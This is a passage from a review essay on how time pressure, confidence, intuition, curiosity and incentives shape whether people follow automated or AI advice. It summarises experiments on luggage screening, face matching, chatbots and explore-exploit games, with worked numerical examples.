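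Answering first took longer, at 55 seconds per puzzle under time pressure, and it did not help everyone equally. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into heavier and lighter overreliers. In a group whose type of help varied from puzzle to puzzle, answering first raised the heavier overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55 to 70 per cent under time pressure. The lighter overreliers did about as well in either order. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs a separate test.

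Two luggage-screening experiments also suggest that the effect of time pressure depends on when people see the advice. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, and they worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, they saw the aid's advice before they inspected the bag, and the shorter limit harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, they saw the advice after their own inspection, and the shorter limit harmed only those who worked alone.

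Advice that arrives after a hurried inspection can make up for what the person missed, while earlier advice may shorten the inspection. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) notes that participants in this research agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. Neither experiment found the overall benefit from time pressure that Rice and colleagues had reported with a reliable aid, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

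In an answer-first task, a deadline can shorten the time people have to examine the case and the time they later have to weigh the advice against their own answer. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, limited the time for each stage in a spatial reasoning task and a count estimation task.

Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time to make the final decision. The effect of having more time for the first look depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their initial answers.

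This is consistent with people anchoring on their own answer and running out of time to change it. A short deadline for reconsidering therefore protects people from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice.

In an advice-first design, where people see the recommendation before they answer, a deadline can instead increase compliance, because accepting the recommendation is usually the quickest way to finish. Speeding up a passport desk could therefore increase or reduce compliance, depending on whether the officer has already committed to an answer when the advice appears.

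When people get access to a chatbot also matters in longer tasks. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents of varying trustworthiness and write an essay justifying a decision. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Some could use a chatbot from the start, others only in the final third of the time, and others not at all.

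In one experiment, people who had a chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse essays when they had 30. The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who began alone but hardly improved those of people who had the chatbot from the start. The experiment measured essay quality, not compliance, but it suggests that early help can discourage people from using spare time to think for themselves.

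### Experiments that found no rise in compliance

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no evidence that time pressure made people depend more on an aid. Participants searched X-rays of bags for guns and knives, uncovering each image piece by piece with the mouse. Of the 45 people in the analysis, 21 had five seconds per bag and 24 had ten. For half the bags, an aid first indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

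Participants were right 90.4 per cent of the time with the longer time limit and 83.7 per cent with the shorter one. Those with the shorter limit also missed more weapons. The aid did not improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with it and 88.3 per cent without it. The shorter limit lowered accuracy about as much with the aid as without it. People also stopped searching harmless bags sooner when they had the aid, but time pressure did not make this effect stronger.

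The study is not strong evidence that compliance stayed the same. Rieger and colleagues compared accuracy, speed and how much people searched with and without the aid, but did not report how often people followed its advice. When time ran out, the experiment recorded "no threat", so some apparent decisions were timeouts. The two groups were also small enough that a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

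In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report a larger experiment in which 485 people answered reasoning questions that tend to prompt a quick but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. One group had a 30-second countdown for each question, and the other had no time limit.

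People consulted the chatbot on 50 per cent of questions with the countdown and 54 per cent without it, so time pressure did not make them consult it more. Those who consulted it followed correct advice 67.4 per cent of the time with the countdown and 80.3 per cent without it. They followed wrong advice 72.3 per cent of the time with the countdown and 74.6 per cent without it. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

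The countdown may have lowered compliance with correct advice simply because some people ran out of time. Shaw and Nave counted an unanswered question as wrong, so someone who read the chatbot's correct answer but didn't respond in time would not have counted as following it. People also had to spend some of their 30 seconds asking the chatbot a question, whereas in most of the other experiments the advice appeared on the screen without their asking.

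Time pressure can also make people worse at choosing when to comply. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation for assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. With the 12-second limit, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues, summarising this experiment, report that they also detected fewer of the system's errors.

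Tatasciore and Loft also varied the system's transparency, meaning how much it revealed about the basis for its advice. With greater transparency, people used the advice more accurately, trusted the system more and found it easier to use. A display that explains its recommendation may therefore still be worth having in an emergency, although greater transparency did not reduce the harm from time pressure, perhaps because people need time to read and use the additional information.

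Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to increase overreliance among 36 military cadets and officers who acted as drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. Some scenarios clearly justified an attack, some clearly did not, and in the rest an attack would remove an enemy but endanger civilians or infrastructure.

Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on these decisions, that of the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of the clear cases for attack, 2 per cent of the clear cases against it and 60 per cent of the moral dilemmas. The clear cases left almost no room for advice to change anyone's mind. The researchers analysed how often people attacked rather than how often they agreed with the AI, so a stable attack rate could hide changes in compliance. If the AI recommended attack in half of the dilemmas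 and restraint in the other half, an equal rise in compliance with both kinds of advice would leave the attack rate unchanged.

### Why the results differ

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differed from the earlier drone studies because their time limit was milder, their task was easier and their aid was only moderately reliable. Their response times support the first point. With ten seconds available, participants averaged about 6.5 seconds to clear a harmless bag and about three to find a weapon, so the five-second limit left them short of time mainly on harmless bags. The time pressure on those bags was (6.5 − 5)/6.5, or 0.23, by the formula of Ordóñez and colleagues. It is 0.64 for someone who needs 5.5 seconds to compare two faces and gets only two seconds, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues.

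However, the strength of the pressure cannot explain everything. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without timers took 76 seconds per puzzle in the advice-first condition, so the recommended limit of 60 seconds gives a pressure score of only 0.21. Yet overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, and people with timers worked much faster than the limit required. In the face-matching task, participants switched almost as often with five seconds of viewing as with two, although five seconds is close to the time people normally take.

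The value of advice depends on how much better the advisor is than the person, so task difficulty and the advisor's reliability are easier to understand together. The table compares the advisor with the person in three of the experiments. The scores from Swaroop and colleagues include half credit for inferior medicines, and the human scores from Rieger and colleagues combine bags judged with and without the aid.

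| Experiment | People with more time | People under pressure | Advisor | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 68% | 63% | 92% | Switch rate rose from 14.8% to 17.7% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 66% | 51% | 70% | Overreliance on advice-first help rose from 41% to 59% |
| Rieger and colleagues | 90% | 84% | 85% | No sign of greater dependence |

In the puzzle experiment, the AI was only slightly better than people without a timer but far better than people who were rushing, so the rushed people had good reason to rely on it more. In the luggage experiment, even the hurried participants did about as well as the aid, so they had little to gain by relying on it. Hua and colleagues' participants had much to gain at every viewing time, and a little more when they had only two seconds.

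People do not always follow an advisor more when the gap between its accuracy and their own grows. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people answering without the chatbot were right 47 per cent of the time with no time limit and 33 per cent with a countdown, yet those with the countdown did not follow the chatbot more. People can respond to the gap only if they have some idea of how good the advisor is. Hua and colleagues told their participants exactly how often the system was right, whereas Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave wrong answers in confident language.

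The order of advice also matters, and when people answer before seeing the advice, it matters which stage the deadline shortens. In their face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues shortened only the first look at the faces. A passport officer with a queue has to hurry through both the first look and the final decision. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that an officer who has already formed a judgement would then change it less often than Hua's participants did.

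## Intuition and confidence in one's own judgement

One prediction is that people with no time to think fall back on gut feeling and reject advice that conflicts with it. The opposite prediction is that they take the advice, because accepting a ready answer is even less work than coming up with a quick one of their own.

Both predictions start from dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). A deadline leaves less time for deliberate thinking. Shaw and Nave add the machine as a "System 3", which gives a hurried person two quick sources of answers, intuition and the machine. They call adopting the machine's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender" and list time pressure among the conditions that make it likely.

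People's choice between automated advice and their own judgement depends largely on whether they already have an answer when the advice arrives, and on how sure they are of it. A passport officer who glances at two faces and immediately thinks "different" can weigh that impression against a display that reads "same", while an officer with no clear impression can rely only on the display.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, reviews earlier experiments with time limits and finds that people seemed to stay with whatever came first, either the recommendation or their own initial decision. The order on the screen is only a rough guide to which came first. An experienced officer comparing faces may reach a judgement before reading the display, and someone who has to enter an answer before seeing the advice may enter a guess.

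Shaw and Nave's experiment with a 30-second countdown shows how hard it is to tell whether people are following their intuition or deferring to a chatbot. Among people who consulted the chatbot at most once, accuracy was 51.5 per cent without the countdown and 34.0 per cent with it, presumably because more of them gave the first answer that came to mind. Among people who consulted it more often, accuracy on questions the chatbot got wrong was 20.4 per cent without the countdown and 12.1 per cent with it. But the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, so these people may have deferred to it or taken it as confirming a hunch.

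Participants followed the chatbot's correct advice less often under the countdown. This fits the first prediction better, because the advice contradicted the tempting answer, but timeouts may also explain the drop.

### Confidence in oneself and in the advisor

People are less likely to take advice when they feel sure of their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale before they saw an AI's answer to a reasoning problem. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, participants were less likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were more confident in their own (odds ratio 0.58). If that ratio applies to each point on the scale, and people at one confidence level switched 50 per cent of the time, those one point higher would switch about 37 per cent of the time.

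*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured how closely people's final answers resembled advice they had requested from a generative AI. People who were more confident in their own planning ability gave answers less like the advice, while those who were more confident in the AI gave answers closer to it. Neither analysis compared people with and without a deadline.

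The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* worked under a time limit for half of their images, but the study did not test whether the time limit changed the link between confidence and advice-taking. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates gave the AI's estimate slightly less weight, though this result was on the border of statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the AI gave its estimate more weight, but the direction of cause is unclear, since seeing the estimate may itself have made them more confident. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, which had no time limit, average confidence was 77 per cent among people with access to a chatbot and 65 per cent among those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

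Confidence is a good guide to when to take advice only if it rises and falls with accuracy, and time pressure may weaken that link. In the face-matching experiment, for example, rushed participants were less accurate but no less confident. Participants who felt certain were wrong 26 per cent of the time, and the system was wrong about 8 per cent of the time. If those errors were independent, a person who felt certain but disagreed with the system would be right only about one time in five.

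In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they doubted the AI. If the same is true of passport officers, showing them how often their own confident judgements are wrong might help more than telling them how accurate the software is.

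People also use their confidence to decide how good an advisor is. Someone who never learns the right answers can still notice how often an advisor agrees with them, and can give more weight to disagreements when they feel sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested this by asking volunteers which of two boxes contained more dots. The boxes appeared for 160 milliseconds, but participants had unlimited time to answer, and to answer again after hearing a virtual advisor's opinion. Even without feedback, participants could tell better advisors from worse ones when the advisors' errors were independent of their own.

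Agreement alone is a poor measure of an advisor's accuracy. If a person is right with probability *a* and an advisor with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on a question with two possible answers they agree with probability:

agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

An advisor who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a person who is right 70 per cent of the time on only 66 per cent of questions. If haste lowers the person's accuracy to 60 per cent, agreement falls to 58 per cent. The advisor then appears less accurate, although only the person's accuracy has changed. People could correct part of this error by giving less weight to disagreements on questions where they felt unsure, but only if they notice that haste has made them less accurate.

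### Thinking style

Some people rely on intuition more than others. Psychologists often measure this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but simple arithmetic shows that it costs 5 cents.

An abstract for a talk at Harvard describes 11 online studies with more than 2,400 participants. People who relied on intuition preferred to get more of their advice from humans than from algorithms, partly because they believed human advisors were more accurate. Yang's *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports a consistent finding that people who relied less on intuition, as indicated by higher scores on the test, expected the algorithm to be more accurate than the human.

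The paper behind the talk appears to be an unpublished manuscript by Heather Yang and Renée Gosline, *Deliberative vs. Intuitive Thinking Precludes Algorithmic Aversion*. According to Yang's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), the journal *Management Science* had rejected it but allowed resubmission.

In an early poster, *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI*, Yang and Gosline (2019) report on four online samples of 183 to 270 people. Participants imagined, for example, that they owned an investment portfolio, and chose how to split their advice between an algorithm and a human advisor. Most of the correlations between thinking-style test scores and preference for the algorithm were between 0.20 and 0.25, though one was close to zero. Correlations of 0.20 to 0.25 mean that thinking style accounts for about 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in people's preferences.

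Thinking style also seems to be distinct from confidence. Stackpole reports in *AI ain't for everyone* (MIT Sloan School of Management) that 62 per cent of people in the early studies were averse to algorithms, and that confidence in the subject did not predict who was averse.

This research measured which advisor people wanted to consult, not whether they followed the advice, and it did not examine time pressure. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less, and people who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were less likely to follow its wrong answers. These results are closer to the reverse of what one might expect, which is that intuitive people would follow an automated advisor less often.

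These findings are compatible because Yang and Gosline's participants chose between a machine and a human advisor, while Shaw and Nave's chose between a machine and their own effort. An intuitive person might prefer a doctor to a diagnostic model but still prefer the model to working through the case alone.

In Shaw and Nave's countdown experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot, but neither reasoning ability nor enjoyment of effortful thinking predicted whether people followed it. The countdown did not significantly change any of these relationships.

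### How intuition leads people to override an AI

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning, to think aloud while deciding whether to accept an AI's predictions. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with the AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. The researchers describe no time limit on individual decisions.

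Participants drew on three kinds of intuition, and each gave them a way to reject a prediction:

- **Intuition about the outcome.** A participant who believed that some truck drivers earn good money ignored a prediction that contradicted this belief. When such a feeling was strong and agreed with the AI, people decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation. When it was weak, they studied the explanation for signs of a mistake and tended to defer if they found none.
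- **Intuition about features**, meaning the individual facts about a case. One participant noticed that the AI had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that "professor" was the wrong answer.
- **Intuition about the limits of AI.** People doubted a prediction when the AI had been wrong about similar cases, when it gave a lot of weight to gender, or when a biography had an unusual format.

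The kind of explanation affected how well these intuitions worked. For half the cases, participants saw how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. For the other half, they saw two similar cases with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. The totals below combine Chen and colleagues' results for the two tasks.

| Explanation | Wrong predictions that people corrected | Right predictions that people rejected |
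|---|---|---|
| Weights of features | 16 of 78 (21%) | 16 of 130 (12%) |
| Similar cases | 34 of 78 (44%) | 16 of 130 (12%) |

With feature weights, the good and bad overrides cancelled out, and people were right exactly as often as the AI, 62.5 per cent of the time. With similar cases, they were right about 71 per cent of the time, more often than either the AI or the participants alone. The study was small, and Chen and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory.

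In 26 of the 32 cases where people rejected a correct prediction, they had also answered wrongly when working alone. Most of these participants mentioned that their intuition disagreed with the AI. People also abandoned correct intuitions. In the income task with feature weights, eight cases involved someone who had been right alone but then followed a wrong prediction, and in five of these the person said they had only a weak feeling about the answer.

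A deadline would probably affect the three kinds of intuition unequally. A feeling about the outcome can come within seconds, but checking the weights or comparing two similar cases takes reading and thought. Hurried people would then override the AI mainly on gut feeling and miss the warning signs that made the similar cases useful.

### When an intuitive deviation is sound

Intuition can be a form of skill. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often have to act within seconds and usually do so without comparing options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type, think of an action that suits it, and imagine how that action would turn out. The commanders actually worked under time pressure, but they had no automated advisor to accept or reject.

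Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on errors of judgement, to establish when such intuitions deserve trust. Their article *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) gives two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. People can feel equally sure of intuitions that meet neither condition, so confidence alone is not enough to justify trust.

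By this standard, a nurse who has watched many patients deteriorate may have good reason to overrule a monitor that shows nothing wrong. A passport officer has weaker grounds for overruling a machine. Faces contain useful cues, but officers rarely find out when they have let an impostor through, so years of experience may make them more confident without teaching them much.

A second good reason to deviate from automated advice is having private information, meaning information the system lacks. Suppose a system predicts that an ambulance will take 12 minutes, but the dispatcher has just heard that a bridge on the route is closed, which adds 10 minutes. The dispatcher should expect the journey to take about 22 minutes, however accurate the system usually is.

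People find it hard to deviate from an algorithm's advice by the right amount. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful. On the day of the closed bridge, a dispatcher who always splits the difference would predict 17 minutes and so follow the system too closely. On an ordinary day, the same dispatcher might guess 20 minutes, see the system's 12 and settle on 16, when they should have stayed closer to 12.

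*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for what only they know, rather than asking for their own forecast. The dispatcher would answer "ten minutes more" on the first day and "no change" on the second. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions when human judgements contain random error, probably because the person's errors then affect only the adjustment and not the whole forecast.

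None of these studies of private information tested the effect of a deadline. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which did limit people's time, people who knew three facts that the AI lacked were still misled by its wrong predictions.

People may also underestimate how much their information overlaps with the AI's. A doctor and an AI that read the same X-ray may both mistake a shadow for a fracture. If the doctor treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, they count the same shadow twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect.

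Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also found correlation neglect, meaning that radiologists treated the two sources of information as independent when they were not. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes their conclusion that these errors kept radiologists from gaining all they could from the AI. Giving the AI too little weight leads radiologists to reject advice they should have followed, and correlation neglect makes them too confident when the AI agrees with them.

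Experience can make people more resistant to good advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that lay people generally gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. Experienced professionals used the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Chen and colleagues cite a similar difference in child welfare, where less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely and senior ones did more screening of their own. That screening may uncover facts the algorithm lacks, but it takes time. A senior caseworker in a hurry might overrule the score out of habit, without doing the checks that justified the habit.

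One response is to decide in advance who handles which cases. According to the work on radiologists, unless people can correct these errors, it is best to give most cases either to a human or to the AI and few to a human with AI assistance. For fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring recommend automating the cases in which the AI is confident and leaving the uncertain ones to people, who would still see its prediction. This could help when time is short, because people would not have to decide under pressure whether to trust their own judgement on the automated cases. But they also could not use private information on those cases, such as the dispatcher's knowledge of the closed bridge.

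## Curiosity and testing the advisor

People sometimes deviate from advice they think is probably right. Trying the alternative may be the only way to learn how it would turn out.

If a passport officer follows the display when it reads "different", the traveller goes for a second check, which will usually reveal whether the display was right. Travellers get no second check when the officer accepts a reading of "same", so an officer who always follows the display will discover some of the system's false alarms but none of the impostors it missed. To learn how often "same" is wrong, the officer has to send some of those travellers for a second check too, including some who look like their photographs.

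That officer is testing the advisor to decide how far to rely on it in future. A person can also deviate from the advice to learn about the options. A courier might try a road that the navigation app never recommends, because finding a better route would help on every later trip. Both reasons depend on having later decisions to improve, but the courier may also take the road simply out of curiosity about where it goes, even with no later trips to plan.

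### When a deviation pays for itself

Suppose the courier earns 0.7 points per delivery on the recommended route. The other road has a 30 per cent chance of yielding 0.9 points per delivery and otherwise yields 0.4, and one trip reveals which. The courier therefore thinks the app is probably right.

The first trip on the other road pays 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55 points on average, which is 0.15 less than the recommended route. If the road turns out to be better, the courier gains 0.2 points on every later delivery. If it turns out to be worse, the courier goes back to the recommended route and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points per later delivery, and with *n* deliveries still to come after the trial:

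net gain from trying the other road = 0.06*n* − 0.15

On average, the trial loses the courier 0.03 points if two deliveries remain after it and gains 0.03 if three remain, so it is worth making only when at least three remain.

A deadline can remove this reason to deviate. If each delivery takes 15 minutes, a courier with an hour left can make one trial and three more deliveries, so the trial is just worthwhile. With 45 minutes left, it is not. But a courier curious enough to give up 0.2 points just to know what the road is like would try it even on the last delivery of the day.

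A deadline that shortens the time for choosing a route without changing the number of deliveries does not affect this calculation. It may still make the courier less likely to explore, because working out what is worth trying takes thought.

The courier's colleagues could also use what the courier learns. On the last delivery, the courier loses 0.15 points by running the trial, but if colleagues have three deliveries left between them, they gain 0.18 on average. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) describes economic theories of this problem. In these theories, short-sighted users have no incentive to explore, although a planner could make users better off overall by getting early users to explore.

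### Exploring with less time

People explore more when they have more choices left to make. Psychologists test this with the Horizon Task, a game in which players choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* describes a version in which players have either one choice or six. Players with only one choice cannot use what they learn from it. In a similar game, *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that players with more choices left picked the option with the best expected payoff less often, and more often picked options they knew less about.

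*Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore-Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two ways of exploring. In directed exploration, a person chooses an option to learn about it, as the courier does. In random exploration, the person's choices vary by chance, and some happen to turn up something new.

Time pressure seems to reduce directed exploration even when the number of choices stays the same. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) asked 99 people to play 40 rounds of a game with four options and 20 choices per round. In some rounds they had unlimited time, and in others they had 400 milliseconds per choice and earned nothing if they were late.

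Under the time limit, participants chose uncertain options less often and gave less attention to payoffs. Their odds of repeating the previous choice were 40 per cent higher. In some rounds, all four options paid the same on average and differed only in how much their payoffs varied. With unlimited time, participants favoured the most variable option, but the time limit weakened that preference.

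This experiment did not include an advisor, and 400 milliseconds is much less time than an officer or a doctor usually has. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which time pressure made people more eager to choose uncertain options. Still, a tendency to repeat choices could affect compliance. A hurried courier who repeats the last choice will follow an app that keeps recommending the usual route, but will ignore it when it suggests a new one.

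### When the advisor does the exploring

An advisor can recommend an unfamiliar option to learn about it. In that case, people experiment by following the advice and stick with what they know by rejecting it.

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, studied how people respond to such advice. They analyzed data from 587 people who played a game with ten boxes. Each box paid a different average number of points, with individual payoffs varying around that average. Participants made 70 choices per task and earned more money if they collected more points.

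Everyone first completed three tasks alone, which showed how much each person tended to explore. In the next three tasks, 442 participants saw a yellow square around the box that an algorithm recommended, while the rest continued without advice. The algorithm learned from the payoffs of the boxes that the participant opened, and recommended the box with the highest score:

score = estimated average payoff + *φ* × uncertainty about that average

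The number *φ* (phi) sets how strongly the algorithm favours boxes it has little information about. Bao and colleagues set it to 0.4 for an "exploitative" algorithm, which mostly recommended boxes that had already given high rewards, 1.4 for a balanced one and 3.3 for an exploratory one.

Suppose the participant has opened one box three times, and the algorithm estimates its average at 60 points with an uncertainty of 5. It estimates an unopened box at 50 with an uncertainty of 10. The exploitative algorithm scores the familiar box at 62 and the unopened one at 54, so it recommends the familiar box. The exploratory algorithm scores them at 76.5 and 83, so it recommends the unopened box.

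In simulations without human players, all three algorithms averaged 61 or 62 points per choice, but participants followed some much more than others.

| Advice | Choices that matched the advice, out of 70 | Average points per choice | Rated helpfulness, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 57.2 (82%) | 60.4 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 54.2 (77%) | 60.8 | 0.65 |
| Exploratory | 35.0 (50%) | 60.0 | 0.45 |
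| None | – | 58.9 | – |

Participants with exploitative or balanced advice earned significantly more than those without advice. The gain from exploratory advice was smaller and not statistically significant.

The agreement rates in the table favour the exploitative algorithm because many people would return to a box that had paid well even if no algorithm recommended it. Bao and colleagues therefore used each person's choices in the first three tasks to estimate how that person would choose alone, and then estimated how much a recommendation added to a box's appeal. By this measure too, people were most inclined to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did.

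The researchers found no preference for algorithms whose tendency to explore resembled the participant's own, though they had expected there might be one. Participants who explored most when alone were the most likely to follow the advice and gained the most from it. They differed from other participants mainly in how randomly they switched between boxes, so there was probably more for steady advice to correct.

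Bao and colleagues suggest that people took consistency as a sign of expertise. An advisor that moves from box to box may seem to be guessing. The helpfulness ratings fit this explanation, but the experiment did not vary consistency separately from risk. Participants may also have rejected exploratory advice because they did not want to risk losing points on the next choice by trying an unfamiliar box.

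Ignoring the advice also made the algorithm look more erratic. If a participant did not open the recommended box, the algorithm learned nothing about it, so it stayed uncertain and kept suggesting exploration. However, the published version, *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm‐Guided Exploration* (2025), reports that participants were reluctant to follow exploratory advice whether or not they had ignored the same recommendation before. This feedback loop therefore cannot fully explain their reluctance.

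Bao and colleagues do not mention a time limit on choices. If time pressure makes people repeat their previous choices, as Wu and colleagues found, it should further reduce compliance with exploratory advice and might increase compliance with consistent advice. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Testing advice by following it

People can also follow advice to find out whether it is good. Lee and Sinchaisri, in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making*, analysed comments from 247 people who had played a kitchen management game. Players assigned tasks to virtual workers and tried to complete orders in as few steps as possible. After the chef left, they played four more rounds with a tip from an algorithm: "Server should cook twice." The tip seemed wrong because the server cooked slowly, but it was part of the best strategy, which took 34 steps.

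Some players tested the tip. One followed it in all four rounds, finishing the first in 36 steps and the others in 34. Another tried it in the first round but needed 41 steps, decided it was a bad tip and took 38 steps in each remaining round without it. A third ignored the tip for two rounds, got stuck at 38 steps, then tried it and finished in 34.

The player who gave up after one attempt blamed the tip, but that attempt had tested both the tip and the player's way of carrying it out. In the courier example, one trial is enough only because a single trip reveals exactly what the courier gains by taking the road.

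Someone with time to check only one or two of an advisor's answers might catch a poor advisor but could not establish that an advisor is good. Suppose an officer thinks a face-matching system is either 90 or 60 per cent accurate, and considers the two equally likely. If a check shows that one of the system's answers was right, the chance that it is 90 per cent accurate rises only from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent. If the check shows that the answer was wrong, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20 per cent. The officer would need to see six correct answers in a row to be more than 90 per cent sure that the system is the more accurate kind.

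How much time or performance people lose by testing advice also matters. One kitchen player complained that following the tip took longer and brought no bonuses. Another followed the tip only in the last two rounds, did slightly worse, and said they would have dropped it if the game had continued. Anyone who looked only at those rounds would have counted this player as accepting the advice.

### Curiosity as a reason to comply

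Curiosity can lead people to accept advice they might otherwise question. In *Trickery*, Kronhardt, Rolfes and Gerken (2024) watched ten people play a game designed to teach them about manipulative software. A narrator asked the players to accept "fine-tuned" keyboard controls, which the designers had deliberately made awkward. All ten accepted at first. Three said they were curious, and one of them wanted to know which controls the narrator preferred.

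At the end of the game, the narrator sent players back to repeat part of it, and the only way out was to quit. Several players carried on to see what new hints would appear on the wall, even though the hints suggested quitting. The players had no deadline, and trying things out is part of the fun of a game. People may be less willing to act on their curiosity when a mistake could hurt someone.

People also cite curiosity as a reason for choosing an AI system. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed pairs of fictional systems to more than 450 people and asked which they would be more likely to trust, and why. One category of answers combined curiosity, interest, fun and excitement, but Inie does not report how many answers fell into it. The systems were fictional, so nobody had to act on their advice.

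Studies of robots that ask for help provide more evidence about behaviour, although a request is not quite advice. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a remotely controlled robot stood outside secure student dormitories at Harvard and asked people to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone and ten of 14 groups did so. When the robot carried cookies and claimed to be making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in.

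Booth and colleagues suggest that some people may have complied because the situation was so unusual, though they did not count curiosity as a reason. Groups often laughed and talked about how novel it was, and one participant admitted letting the robot in only to share a video of it. If novelty explains part of the compliance, that part should shrink as robots become common.

A field study on a university campus gave clearer evidence of curiosity. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), Yu, Wang and colleagues built a delivery robot that stopped at a puddle as if unsure whether to continue. Two lenses on the robot then opened, and anyone who looked through them could read a request for help. The researchers recorded 29 times when individuals or groups helped. They interviewed people from 24 of these, and 14 named curiosity as their reason for stopping or approaching.

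People approached the robot out of curiosity but helped it for other reasons. Some felt sorry for it, and four thought their answer would help it learn.

None of these studies of curiosity gave people a deadline. Wu and colleagues did, but their experiment had no advisor. The campus study comes closest to showing how being in a hurry affects curiosity. Of the 21 people interviewed who noticed the robot but walked on, three said they were in a rush. On the busiest path, which led from public transport to the university's main buildings, people helped the robot about once for every 930 passers-by, based on the researchers' traffic estimates. At the two quieter sites, they helped about once for every 200. Commuters in a hurry may have had no time to be curious, but people in a crowd may also have missed the robot or left it for someone else to help.

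## Incentives, blame and the price of time

Commuters who hurried past the robot saved the time it would have taken to help. Accepting automated advice without checking it also saves time, which can be reason enough to comply. On this view, people compare what they would probably gain by following the advice with what they would probably gain by working the problem out themselves, minus the value of the time that would take.

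Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The advisor is right 75 per cent of the time, and following it takes no time. The person is right 85 per cent of the time after 30 seconds of work. If each second costs *c* points, then:

value of following = 0.75 × 100 = 75

value of working it out = 0.85 × 100 − 30*c* = 85 − 30*c*

Taking the advisor's answer is better than working the problem out if the person loses more than a third of a point per second. At 0.2 points a second, working the problem out is worth 79 points, so the person should never just take the advisor's answer. At 0.5 points a second, working it out is worth 70 points, so the person should always take the advisor's answer. In both cases, the person estimates that the advisor is right 75 per cent of the time.

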